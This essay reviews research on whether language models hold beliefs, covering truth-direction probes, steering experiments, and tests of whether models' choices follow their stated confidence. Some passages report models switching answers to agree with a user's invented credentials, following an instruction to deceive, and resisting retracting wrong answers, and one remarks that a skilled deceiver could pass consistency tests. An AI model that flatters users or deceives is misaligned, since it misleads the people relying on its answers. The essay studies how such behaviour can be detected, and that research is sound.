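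Their argument shows that accuracy is easier to test, but not that it is part of what belief is. The two standards also differ less in practice than they seem to. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on questions where the model should have true beliefs given its training data, and choosing those questions requires judging what it would be reasonable for the model to conclude. If the questions are chosen fairly, the model with the faulty sensors would not have to be right about the King's Road.

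### Whether internal findings need behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that findings about a model's internals are too fragile to support claims about its beliefs unless researchers also study how it behaves in many different settings. One of their worries is that researchers use probes to test for whatever concepts they already have in mind. In the Othello network, probes for "black" and "white" gave very different results from probes for "my turn" and "your turn".

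Friedman and Duede's main objection is that a state could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements without being a belief. It might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A driver with a flight to catch may accept that the King's Road is jammed and leave an hour early, although he thinks it is probably clear. His acceptance guides what he does and has to fit with the rest of his plans, as a belief would. If he learns that his flight is delayed, he may stop allowing for a jam, but his opinion about the traffic stays the same. Unlike belief, acceptance depends on what is at stake as well as on the evidence. Friedman and Duede doubt that existing probes are precise enough to distinguish the two.

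Researchers could use a probe to look for this difference. They could give a chatbot the same traffic report several times, changing only how bad it would be for the driver to be late, and then change the report while keeping those stakes the same. The internal mark for "The King's Road is jammed" would look like a belief if it changed with the report but not with the stakes, and more like an acceptance if it changed only with the stakes. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for such a test would be a research task in itself.

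To support their case, Friedman and Duede cite the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. Scientists have to see birds fly before they can ask what feathers contribute. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training, the prompts, the available tools and the contents of the context window. They also recommend severe tests, meaning tests that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail.

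This is a good argument against relying on probes alone. It is weaker against Herrmann and Levinstein, who already require that a model use its marks, though the umbrella example checks this in only one situation. The argument also doesn't show that behaviour would be enough, and Friedman and Duede don't say that work inside models is worthless. They mainly want to know how to predict models and when to trust them, and they think researchers can study this while largely setting aside whether models have beliefs. But if we do want to know whether a chatbot believes that the road is jammed, relying on behaviour alone brings back the problem of telling a chatbot that informs the driver from one that misleads him.

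### Whether models acquire and revise beliefs as people do

Psychofunctionalists hold that cognitive science has to discover what the role of belief is, and that common sense gives only a first description of it. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Science of Belief*, compare this to the study of gold, which people could recognize by its look long before chemists found out what it is. Psychologists may find that beliefs form, persist and change in ways nobody would have guessed. A state in a language model could then meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements and still not be a belief.

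Porot and Mandelbaum describe findings of this kind about people, and argue that people automatically believe whatever they read or hear and need effort to reject it. If someone is busy with a demanding task when she reads that corn is Angola's second major export, with a note that this is false, she may later remember the claim as true. People much more rarely remember a sentence as false when it was marked as true.

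They also argue that people store beliefs in separate fragments rather than in one connected web. When a person guesses several times what share of the world's roads is in India, the average of her guesses tends to be closer to the truth than any single guess, and more so the longer she waits between them. This suggests that she draws on different information each time. People revise their beliefs fairly rationally on matters they don't much care about, but they often explain away evidence that threatens their self-image.

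Language models may well not work like this. It is unclear what would count as effort in a network that performs the same kind of calculation for every token, or whether a chatbot has a self-image to protect. But the finding about fragments makes Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements easier to meet. If human beliefs are consistent only within fragments, it would be unfair to deny that a model has beliefs just because its answers on one subject conflict with its answers on another.

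The philosopher Grace Helton argues that people have a belief only if they can change it in response to strong evidence against it. A chatbot's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it may seem unable to change anything it learned in training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models also learn from what is in the context window. They cite evidence that GPT-2, given a series of examples, improved with each one much as an ideal reasoner would. On their view, a model's activations could amount to beliefs that it revises during a conversation, even if the information stored in its weights could not amount to beliefs.

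Ned Block's general objection to psychofunctionalism is that a definition based on human psychology may wrongly exclude intelligent beings whose minds work differently. Porot and Mandelbaum seem to avoid the narrowest version of the view, because they find it plausible that many animals have beliefs, including honeybees and paper wasps. If wasps can have beliefs, then defending a self-image can't be a requirement for belief.

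The rest of the role is less specific to humans. Porot and Mandelbaum count claims that people absorb automatically as beliefs, mainly because people then use them as premises in further reasoning. For a chatbot, the corresponding test would be whether a traffic report changes its internal mark for "The King's Road is jammed", whether that change affects its conclusions about arrival times and detours, and whether the mark and the conclusions change back when the traffic service reports that the road has cleared.

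## Do models contain a state that tracks truth and guides their output?

On the representationalist view, a chatbot has something much like a belief if it internally marks sentences as true or false and uses the marks to decide what to write. Since 2022, researchers have looked for such marks by training probes on models' activations and have edited the activations to see whether the output changes. They have found that many models separate simple true sentences from false ones. They disagree about whether a single state does this for every subject, and it is hard to tell a state that marks truth from one that marks what people commonly say.

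### How a probe experiment works

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) gives a clear example of the method. Its simplest dataset contains 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half true and half false. The researchers run each sentence through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with 32 layers, and record the 4,096 numbers that a given layer produces at the final full stop. They choose the full stop because only the last position can reflect the whole sentence.

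They then train a probe on 1,116 of the sentences. After subtracting the average activations, the probe computes a score, s, as in the umbrella example but with 4,096 weights instead of two. It turns the score into a probability that the sentence is true:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. The umbrella sentence's score of 2.2 gives 0.90, and its score of −1.8 after the edit gives 0.14. Training adjusts the weights until true sentences get high probabilities and false ones low probabilities. The trained weights define the arrow, which researchers call a truth direction.

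Poulis and colleagues use the remaining 478 sentences to test whether the probe works on sentences it was not trained on. They measure how often a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. This measure, called AUROC, is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for one no better than guessing, and 0 if every false sentence scores higher than every true one.

New sentences about cities are an easy test of a probe, because they have the same form as the sentences it was trained on. New subjects and wording make the test harder. It also helps to check whether a classifier using only superficial features of the text would do as well as the probe. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) trained probes on a small Google model to distinguish coherent statements from contradictions, paradoxes and the like. The best probe had a balanced accuracy of 79% (chance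 is 50%), while classifiers given only the text's length or its words and letters reached at most 54%.

Lee points out that a successful probe shows that the information is accessible, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers edit the activations, as in the umbrella example. They add a multiple of the truth direction at one layer and check whether the model now treats a false sentence as true. If it does, and shifts of the same size in arbitrary directions don't have this effect, the model probably relies on what the probe detected.

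### The first probes and the negation test

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences that people had labelled as true or false, and the probes were accurate on their datasets. But a probe that learns from labels can pick up anything that the sentences labelled true have in common, which may be something other than their truth.

Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels in 2022. They relied on the fact that a sentence and its negation can't both be true or both be false. For each sentence x⁺ and its negation x⁻, their probe produces two probabilities, and training makes the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

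[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first part penalises a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second penalises uncertainty by adding the square of the smaller probability. Without it, a probe that always gave 0.5 would get a perfect score. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is the capital of France" and 0.2 to its negation. The first part is (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01, and the second is 0.2², or 0.04, so the loss is 0.05.

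The formula doesn't refer to truth. If the probe gave 0.2 to the sentence and 0.9 to the negation, the loss would still be 0.05, so a probe for falsehood scores as well as a probe for truth. The same is true of a probe for any other property that a sentence has exactly when its negation lacks it. For example, many people falsely believe that bats are blind, and a probe for common belief scores as well on this claim as a probe for truth.

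| What the probe detects (invented figures) | "Bats are blind" | "Bats are not blind" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Common belief | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods and found that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Azaria and Mitchell's data included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". In their later paper on the four criteria, Herrmann and Levinstein report that adding negated sentences to a set of common facts reduced the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probes from over 80% to roughly chance level (between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method). The probes failed even after some training on other negated sentences, and the consistency method was also unreliable on negated sentences.

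Poulis and colleagues have since shown how such a failure can arise. In layers 4 to 10 of their main model, a probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones like "Paris is not in Australia". It behaved as if it were detecting whether the city and country belong together, which gives the right answer only for sentences without "not". In the middle layers, a probe trained on the same sentences also worked well on the negated ones.

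Lennart Bürger and colleagues had already proposed in 2024 that models have two directions of this kind, one that reverses under negation and one that doesn't. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), their classifier judged clear truths and falsehoods with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. Poulis and colleagues found that in their own, closely related model, the reversing direction is much stronger at layer 7, the two are about equally important at layer 12, and the stable one becomes stronger by the middle layers. The two-part pattern therefore seems to be a stage in how the model processes a sentence.

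So the failure of the early probes doesn't show that the models had no internal state that tracks truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the same point about later probes, which can fail even when another linear probe can recover the information about truth.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded to the dispute with carefully made sets of simple sentences. They found that true and false sentences separate along a straight line in the activations, and that a probe trained on one set also works on sets with other topics and sentence structures. Shifting the activations along this line made the model treat false statements as true and vice versa, which is better evidence for a belief-like state than the probe's accuracy alone. However, they tested only plain factual statements, and only at particular layers.

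### All four criteria together

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, not just accuracy. They trained linear probes on the residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to) and on individual attention heads (the components that carry information from one token to another).

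Large models did well on accuracy. They also did well on use, because steering (shifting the activations along a probe's direction) reliably changed their later behaviour. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects, which counts towards uniformity. The results for attention heads were particularly encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have attitudes to propositions on some standard accounts of belief, including a minimal functionalism that requires little more than a state with roughly the right role.

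These results are an advance on the early probes, which researchers trained for accuracy or consistency alone. People's beliefs aren't fully coherent either, so the moderate coherence isn't a serious objection, but it makes the marks less useful for identifying a model's opinion on a particular question.

A harder requirement is that a single state meet all four criteria. Suppose a model had one state that tracked truth on every subject but never affected its output, and several others that each affected the output on only one subject. Researchers could find accuracy, uniformity and use in this model without finding any state that had all three. Steering is therefore most informative when it uses the same direction that separates true statements from false ones across subjects.

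### One truth direction or several

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found some evidence of such a split. They trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one kind generally worked well on the others.

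They then used a smaller Llama model to separate general directions from specific ones. They trained a probe on all the kinds of statement together, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. After several rounds, they could still find directions that identified truth in one kind of statement but were close to guessing on the rest. General and specific truth directions therefore coexist, and a probe trained on one subject may pick up a mixture of the two. This explains why some earlier studies found that probes transfer well while others found that they don't.

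To find out which directions matter to the model, Ying and colleagues steered the smaller model on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Steering along the specific directions raised this by 0.05 on average, and steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If a correct answer had been ten times as likely as the wrong one, these changes would make it about 10.5 and 9.3 times as likely. The effects are small, and were largest where the model already strongly favoured the right answer. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that a probe can read this sum but the model doesn't use it. They also suggest that the result may reflect a mismatch in the data, since the training data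 for the general direction included cases of flattery, while the questions tested only factual knowledge. This explanation would be less damaging to the idea of a single truth mark.

The probes trained on ordinary statements failed on flattery. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again after adding an invented biography of a user with a relevant degree who favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the user's answer. The probes barely distinguished these cases from ones in which the model kept its answer, with ranking scores of about 0.55. They transferred better in the models before posttraining. When Ying and colleagues left ethical statements out of the probes' training data, the score for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.74 before posttraining and 0.62 after it.

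This failure is hard to interpret because the model may not have been lying. It can be reasonable to change one's mind when someone with a doctorate in mathematics says that the answer is A. If the model did change its mind, a probe that read its beliefs should mark the new answer as true, but an experiment that treated the answer as a lie would count this as an error. A probe trained on the flattery cases did detect them, so the activations carry some trace of the switch. But the model may carry a trace of having given way to the user without representing the new answer as false. Removing the biography and asking again would help, since a model that had only been agreeing with the user should return to its first answer.

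Poulis and colleagues found that transfer also fails as statements become harder to check. Some of their sentences require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these sentences had a ranking score of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on them. Similarly, probes trained on sums with one operation did well on other such sums, worse on those with two operations, and worse still on those with three, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13".

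The arithmetic results are weaker evidence against a single truth direction than they look, because the models may have had no opinion about the sums. Someone who glances at the last sum without working it out has no belief about whether it is correct. Likewise, if a model hasn't worked it out by the final token, there is no opinion for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare their probes with the models' answers, so their results don't rule this out. The counting sentences are better evidence, because a probe trained on them found a fair amount of information about truth, and the probe trained on shorter lists missed most of it.

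The wording around a statement can also change how a model represents its truth. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the truth direction for such facts turned almost to a right angle from the original one. A belief shouldn't change just because someone asks about it, but the content here may be the same even if the model now stores it in a different place. Adding the question also made probes trained on arithmetic better at recognising simple facts. Probes can still work after other changes of format. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a probe trained on plain text to sentences in a chat format, and it still reached ranking scores of 0.92 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.99 on a smaller Qwen model.

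Poulis and colleagues tested models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, none of which write out their reasoning. A larger model might finish more of the calculation before the last token. A reasoning model can write "52 divided by 4 is 13" into its context, which makes the original claim nearly as easy to check as a fact about Paris. These experiments therefore don't establish that the strongest current systems lack a general mark for truth. But the idea that any language model has one truth direction, which a researcher can find at one layer with one set of sentences, looks wrong.

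### Truth, or what people say is true

Even a probe that worked on every subject might be detecting something other than truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* concludes that researchers can find out what a probe measures only by testing it on cases where the properties it might be detecting differ. If they train a probe only on cases where the model gives the answer it is supposed to give and that answer is also true, the probe may have learned to detect either property, and more examples of the same kind won't show which. Ying and colleagues cite a study by Xianxuan Long and others in which researchers told a model to deceive, and the probes followed the answer it was instructed to give rather than the truth.

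Common opinion is harder to separate from truth than an instruction is, because the two agree on most sentences that are settled enough to train a probe. In Ying and colleagues' data, probes trained on facts about the world also accepted fictional statements like "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", so the property they detect may be broader than literal truth. That statement is literally false, but it is true in the story, and many texts say so. A state that marks it the same way as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" might track truth while taking the story for granted, as people do when they discuss a novel, or it might track agreement with the relevant texts.

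*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* offers some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. It compared false claims that people in some past era believed with false claims they didn't believe, and found that the direction separating the two groups was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. These models therefore seem to represent whether people at the time believed a claim separately from whether it is true. But what an earlier era believed is not what people commonly say now, and the paper accepts that its truth probe may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is.

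A model's own mistakes provide another kind of evidence. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models sometimes take back wrong answers but are generally reluctant to, even when they have the necessary knowledge. Probes showed that the models tended to internally mark answers they stood by as correct and answers they took back as incorrect, even when these marks were wrong. Steering the marks changed whether the models took an answer back. A false belief would work the same way, since people also defend a mistake as long as they think it is right. The marks are also harder to explain as tracking common opinion, because a model may make up a wrong answer that nobody else has given. They might still reflect something other than belief, such as the model's commitment to what it has already written.

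Researchers could test the two explanations more directly with a popular myth, such as the claim that bats are blind. In one run, they could put a zoologist's report that bats see well into the context. In another, they could add a survey in which nearly everyone said that bats are blind. The report is evidence about bats, while the survey is mostly evidence about what people think. If the internal mark for "Bats are blind" falls sharply after the report and hardly changes after the survey, it behaves like a mark for truth. If it rises after the survey and doesn't change after the report, it behaves like a mark for common opinion. Context can change these marks in at least some cases. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Stefan Schouten and others in which placing a premise before a sentence shifted the probe's output for that sentence.

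Until tests that separate truth from common opinion succeed across many subjects, good results on accuracy and use show only that a model distinguishes claims that are both true and widely accepted from claims that are neither, and that this distinction affects what it writes. This refutes the idea that nothing inside a model corresponds to the difference between Paris being in France and Paris being in Australia. If the internal state turns out to track common opinion, the model may still have beliefs about what people say, but a high score for "Bats are blind" wouldn't show that it believes bats are blind.

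## Does one degree of belief predict a model's answers and choices?

Researchers also try to measure a model's confidence using only what it writes, and then report that it is, say, 75% confident of something. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers generally mean such reports literally. Researchers attribute confidence about who directed a film or whether an inference is valid, not just the probability that a model gives a certain word. Many of them also want to train honest models, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a careful expert, which suggests that they don't see the reported confidence as merely a useful number. Some researchers avoid the literal reading. *BASIL* (2025), which measures how flattery distorts models' probability estimates, uses "beliefs" for the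 estimates themselves and doesn't assume that they correspond to internal states.

Keeling and Street take credences to be internal states that help cause behaviour, so the reports, read literally, are true only if models have such states. They find it plausible but unproven that models do. A model can move around a simulated room by text commands and then describe it. Degrees of confidence might explain this, but so might learned patterns in language. They also point out that a probe could pick out true sentences if the model had only desires and no credences, provided the desires were stronger for truths than for falsehoods.

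Even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may fail. Researchers can ask a model to state a probability, ask it the same question many times and count the answers, or read the probability it assigns to "yes". A stated probability is itself a sampled answer, so it depends partly on chance. Counting answers reduces this problem, but the counts depend on the temperature and on whether sampling excludes unlikely tokens. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 with every token allowed, but they see no explanation of why the spread of answers should match the model's confidence.

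They also reject the formula that Hofweber and colleagues proposed for turning the probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing into a credence. The formula leaves out replies like "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an opinion, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". The result also changes when someone rewords the question.

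These are good reasons not to equate any one response with a belief. They matter less if each response is only a rough measurement and many different measurements agree.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested for this kind of agreement. They collected 500 cases in each of three domains. In one, the model reads a patient's profile and considers whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In another, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players have hidden roles, and considers whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it predicts which of two versions of a social science experiment will produce the higher average result.

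Each case comes with sixteen separate prompts. Three are questions about how likely the unknown is, answered with a number, a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five ranges. The other thirteen call for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, ranging from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

If a model has a degree of belief about a patient's kidneys, all sixteen answers should depend on it. Smolin and Wilder therefore give each case one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1. They assume that z accounts for everything the answers have in common, so that an observer who knew z could learn nothing more about one answer from another. The model's stated probability varies around z. For a decision, they use

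logit Pr(act) = α + β · logit(z)

where the logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p). The numbers α and β describe how a model responds to one prompt, and they stay the same for every patient. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −α/β, and β sets how sharply its behaviour changes around that threshold.

Suppose β is 2 and α is 1.386 for the screening decision. The threshold is then z = 1/3, where logit(z) is −0.693. For a patient with z = 0.4, logit(z) is −0.405, so the formula gives 1.386 − 0.811 = 0.575, or a 64% chance that the model recommends screening. For a patient with z = 0.2, the chance is 20%. If β were 10 and the threshold stayed the same, the model would behave almost as if it had a strict cutoff.

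| Degree of belief, z | Chance of recommending screening if β = 2 | Chance if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 95% |

The test means little unless the formula is simple, because a flexible enough formula could encode any behaviour in a single number. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so in their formula a higher z always makes the model more likely to act. A model whose decisions were unrelated to its stated probabilities would fit this formula badly.

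They estimated α and β on some of the cases and tested the predictions on others. For each test case, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They measured the predictions by concordance, which extends the ranking score used for probes to answers with more than two options, so guessing still scores 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers (R²). Weaker models scored much lower.

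Giving each case a second hidden number didn't detectably improve the predictions, which is some evidence that one number is enough. A second number would have helped if, for example, the model's caution had varied from patient to patient independently of its estimate of the risk. For the strongest models, the predictions also stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two domains and tested it on the third.

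They then checked how much an observer loses by relying on a single stated probability instead of all the other answers together, comparing how far each method's concordance exceeds 0.5. For example, if the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability gave 0.87, the stated probability would recover 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%, of the predictive performance. For the best models, the actual figure was over 90%. A stated probability is partly a matter of chance, as Keeling and Street say, but in these models it is a good guide to the rest of their answers. This does not show that it matches a credence inside the model.

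### Three versions of the same decision

Twelve of the thirteen decisions belong to matched sets, which present the same choice in different words. In one set, one prompt tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%. A second prompt offers a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. A third tells the model that missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient.

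These should all lead to the same choice. If the probability of disease is z, the bet's expected gain is

2z − (1 − z) = 3z − 1

which is positive when z is above 1/3. In the version about costs, screening has an expected cost of 1 − z, because it is a waste if the patient is healthy, and not screening has an expected cost of 2z. Screening is cheaper when 1 − z is less than 2z, which again means when z is above 1/3. The other sets use ratios of 4, 9 and 19 to 1, for thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

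The strongest models' thresholds came close to the instructed ones in every version. Weaker models' thresholds depended on the wording, and these models often needed a higher z before they would accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder remark that this isn't necessarily irrational, since it could be risk aversion. They suggest that weaker models also have degrees of belief, because they still accept bets more often as z rises in each version, but don't hold them as probabilities.

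That suggestion makes the main test rather lenient. Suppose a model puts the chance of disease at 60% and turns down the bet at 2 to 1, although its own estimate implies an expected gain of 0.8 points. If it reliably accepts the bet whenever its estimate is above 70%, the formula will still predict its choices very well. A high concordance score therefore shows that a model's choices follow its stated probabilities, but not that the choices make sense given those probabilities. The matched sets are the stricter test, and only the strongest models come close to passing it.

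Each case also involves only one decision about one yes-or-no unknown. A coding agent that works for hours has to keep track of many uncertain things at once, and Smolin and Wilder haven't shown that their method would predict what it does. They also prompt the model to reason in writing before it answers, and in another experiment the inferred degree of belief depended partly on the content of that reasoning.

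### When actions don't follow stated confidence

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much less agreement in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They measured how confident seven models were about questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed the models the market's odds and asked them to bet. Each model bet on the side its own confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side in most cases.

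The better side of a bet depends on the odds as well as on the model's confidence. Suppose a model is 60% confident that something will happen and the market puts it at 75%. A ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't happen costs 25 cents, but is worth 40 cents if the model's estimate is right. The model should therefore bet against the event even though it considers the event likely, and simply backing the likelier outcome would be a mistake. Most of the errors can't be explained by the model reasonably updating on the market's figure, because betting against the event would still be better if its confidence rose from 60% to 70%.

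Pal and colleagues checked that the models could handle such bets by offering them odds on a fair coin. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly. The models also tended to choose the same side of the market whether the researchers told them to maximise their money or its logarithm, which favours smaller bets. Their bets were therefore consistent with each other but not with their stated confidence. The models may have used a different estimate of the probability, or a simple rule such as backing the favourite.

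Two further experiments didn't depend on skill at betting. In one, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. The prompt described the tool as reliable. In the other, a user told the models that their answer was wrong. A consistent model should search or defer to the user more often when it is less confident. Most models did so only to a moderate degree, and in some cases a model's confidence had almost no relation to whether it searched.

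These two experiments conflict with Smolin and Wilder's results more directly than the betting does because, like Smolin and Wilder's tests, they require only that actions follow confidence. The conflict is probably due in part to differences between the models. Pal and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and Smolin and Wilder also got poor results from weaker models. But greater ability may not be enough, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. A model whose screening decisions follow its stated probabilities may still not look something up when it should.

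Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap and think both are partly right. Their measurements may have missed the confidence that the models act on, or the models may have no fixed confidence to measure. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) supports a version of the first explanation. If a model's stated confidence mostly reflects its commitment to an answer, it is a poor measure of how likely the model considers that answer to be correct. Smolin and Wilder may have avoided this problem by asking about a patient or a player rather than an answer the model had already given.

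Sometimes a model's confidence is informative but the model doesn't act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering questions when the penalty for a mistake was so high that they should often have declined. They would have lost less by following a rule based on their own stated confidence. Training may have taught them to answer regardless of the penalty. If a model almost always answers, the fact that it answered is weak evidence of how confident it is.

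### What a stated probability leaves out

A model's decisions may also reflect information that its stated probability omits. Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but recommends treating only half of them. If that half turns out to have heart disease more often than the rest, the model's decisions must draw on information about the patients' health that the 30% leaves out.

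In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They used four diagnostic tasks and asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. In all sixteen combinations of model and task, the decision carried information about whether the patient was ill that the probability did not. Using the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 15% on average for Llama, but by only 5% or 6% for the others.

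They also tested whether a model's choices move in the right direction as its stated probability rises. The choices clearly did in nine of the sixteen combinations and clearly didn't in one, Llama's diagnoses of children with fever. The results in the other six were compatible with choices that sometimes stay the same as the probability rises but never move the wrong way.

Neither test assumes anything about the model's goals, so both are useful when those goals are unknown. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests if and only if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a roughly rational agent that really holds the stated belief. They add that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

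These findings fit well with Smolin and Wilder's, which is unsurprising, since Wilder worked on both studies. A stated probability can omit some information and still recover over 90% of the predictive performance. When Smolin and Wilder inferred z from all sixteen answers, the strongest models' decisions added little information about the truth. The omission therefore seems to come mostly from relying on a single report, and someone who needs a better estimate can ask several questions.

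### Probabilities that contradict each other

A different group of studies asks whether a model's probabilities for different claims fit together. Suppose a model puts the chance that a patient has high blood pressure at 40%. It puts the chance of heart disease at 50% if she has it and 20% if she doesn't. Her overall chance of heart disease should then be

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32

and a model that gives it as 20% has contradicted itself. Yamin and colleagues found that models' errors of this kind were typically much larger than those of a statistical method trained on the true frequencies. Models whose decisions matched their stated probabilities weren't reliably better at this.

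Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, likewise conclude that models' probabilistic beliefs are not consistently coherent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that coherence depends on how researchers collect the probabilities. Probabilities collected in separate conversations often broke basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. Stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation, but that is an easier test because the model can fit each new figure to its earlier ones.

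Without written reasoning, the models in that study also failed to revise their probabilities accurately when given new evidence. More capable models may be more coherent in general. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models broke logical and probabilistic rules less often than smaller ones.

This does not contradict Smolin and Wilder, who ask sixteen questions about one unknown and never compare it with another. A model could have a stable degree of belief about each claim and act on it, even if its degrees of belief about related claims conflicted. Such a model would do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion and badly on their coherence criterion. Its choices about any one claim would be predictable, but it would be unreliable whenever it had to combine several claims, for example to estimate how likely a driver is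 to be late if either of two roads may be jammed.

### Choices and the reasons given for them

A model's choices may be predictable even when the reasons it gives for them are wrong. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as two drugs, and name the feature that mattered most. Each drug had a rating of low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients keep taking it. They used each model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave to each feature, then predicted its choices in new cases.

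Suppose these weights are 1.2 for efficacy and 0.8 for safety. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and they are equal otherwise. The total for A is 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, which means a 40% chance that the model picks A. The predicted choice is B, and safety is the feature that favours B most.

Across all the models and themes, the predicted choice matched the actual one 80.4% of the time, but the feature the model named matched the predicted one only about 61% of the time. The models weren't naming features at random, since they almost never named the thickness of the border on the drug's label when Freedman and Toni substituted it for durability. Agreement between the named and predicted features was also much higher in some cases, reaching 85% when GPT-5-mini reasoned about public policies.

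The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the weights are estimates. If safety and efficacy contribute almost equally to a choice, the model can easily name one as most important when the formula gives more weight to the other. Still, the results are a reason to trust a model's stated probability more than its explanation. A doctor, too, may know quite well which drug she would prescribe but be wrong about which factor decided her choice.

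### Whether prediction is enough

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the results are evidence of belief. For example, an ordinary risk calculator could turn a patient's age and medical history into a single score and use it to answer all sixteen questions. That score would predict the calculator's answers perfectly, but hardly anyone would say that the calculator believes the patient is ill.

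In a newsletter post, Wilder agrees that "systems can be perfectly predictable without having 'beliefs'". He thinks the predictions also have to come from treating the system as at least somewhat rational, because any behaviour will fit some sufficiently strange set of beliefs and preferences. This requirement doesn't clearly exclude the calculator, whose output changes sensibly with evidence about kidneys. But the language models have a wider range. A formula fitted to their decisions about patients and experiments also predicts how they vote in Werewolf, a game the calculator can't play. An interpretationist can add that the calculator, like a thermostat, follows a rule that already predicts everything it does.

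This reply won't satisfy a representationalist, or anyone who shares Keeling and Street's view that a credence has to help cause behaviour. Observers calculate z from a model's answers, and the model may contain nothing that corresponds to it. Sixteen answers that rise and fall together probably have a common cause, but that cause could be the patient's profile, which appears in every prompt. A model with sixteen separate processes, each sensitive to the patient's age and history of diabetes, might produce much the same pattern without forming an overall estimate of the risk.

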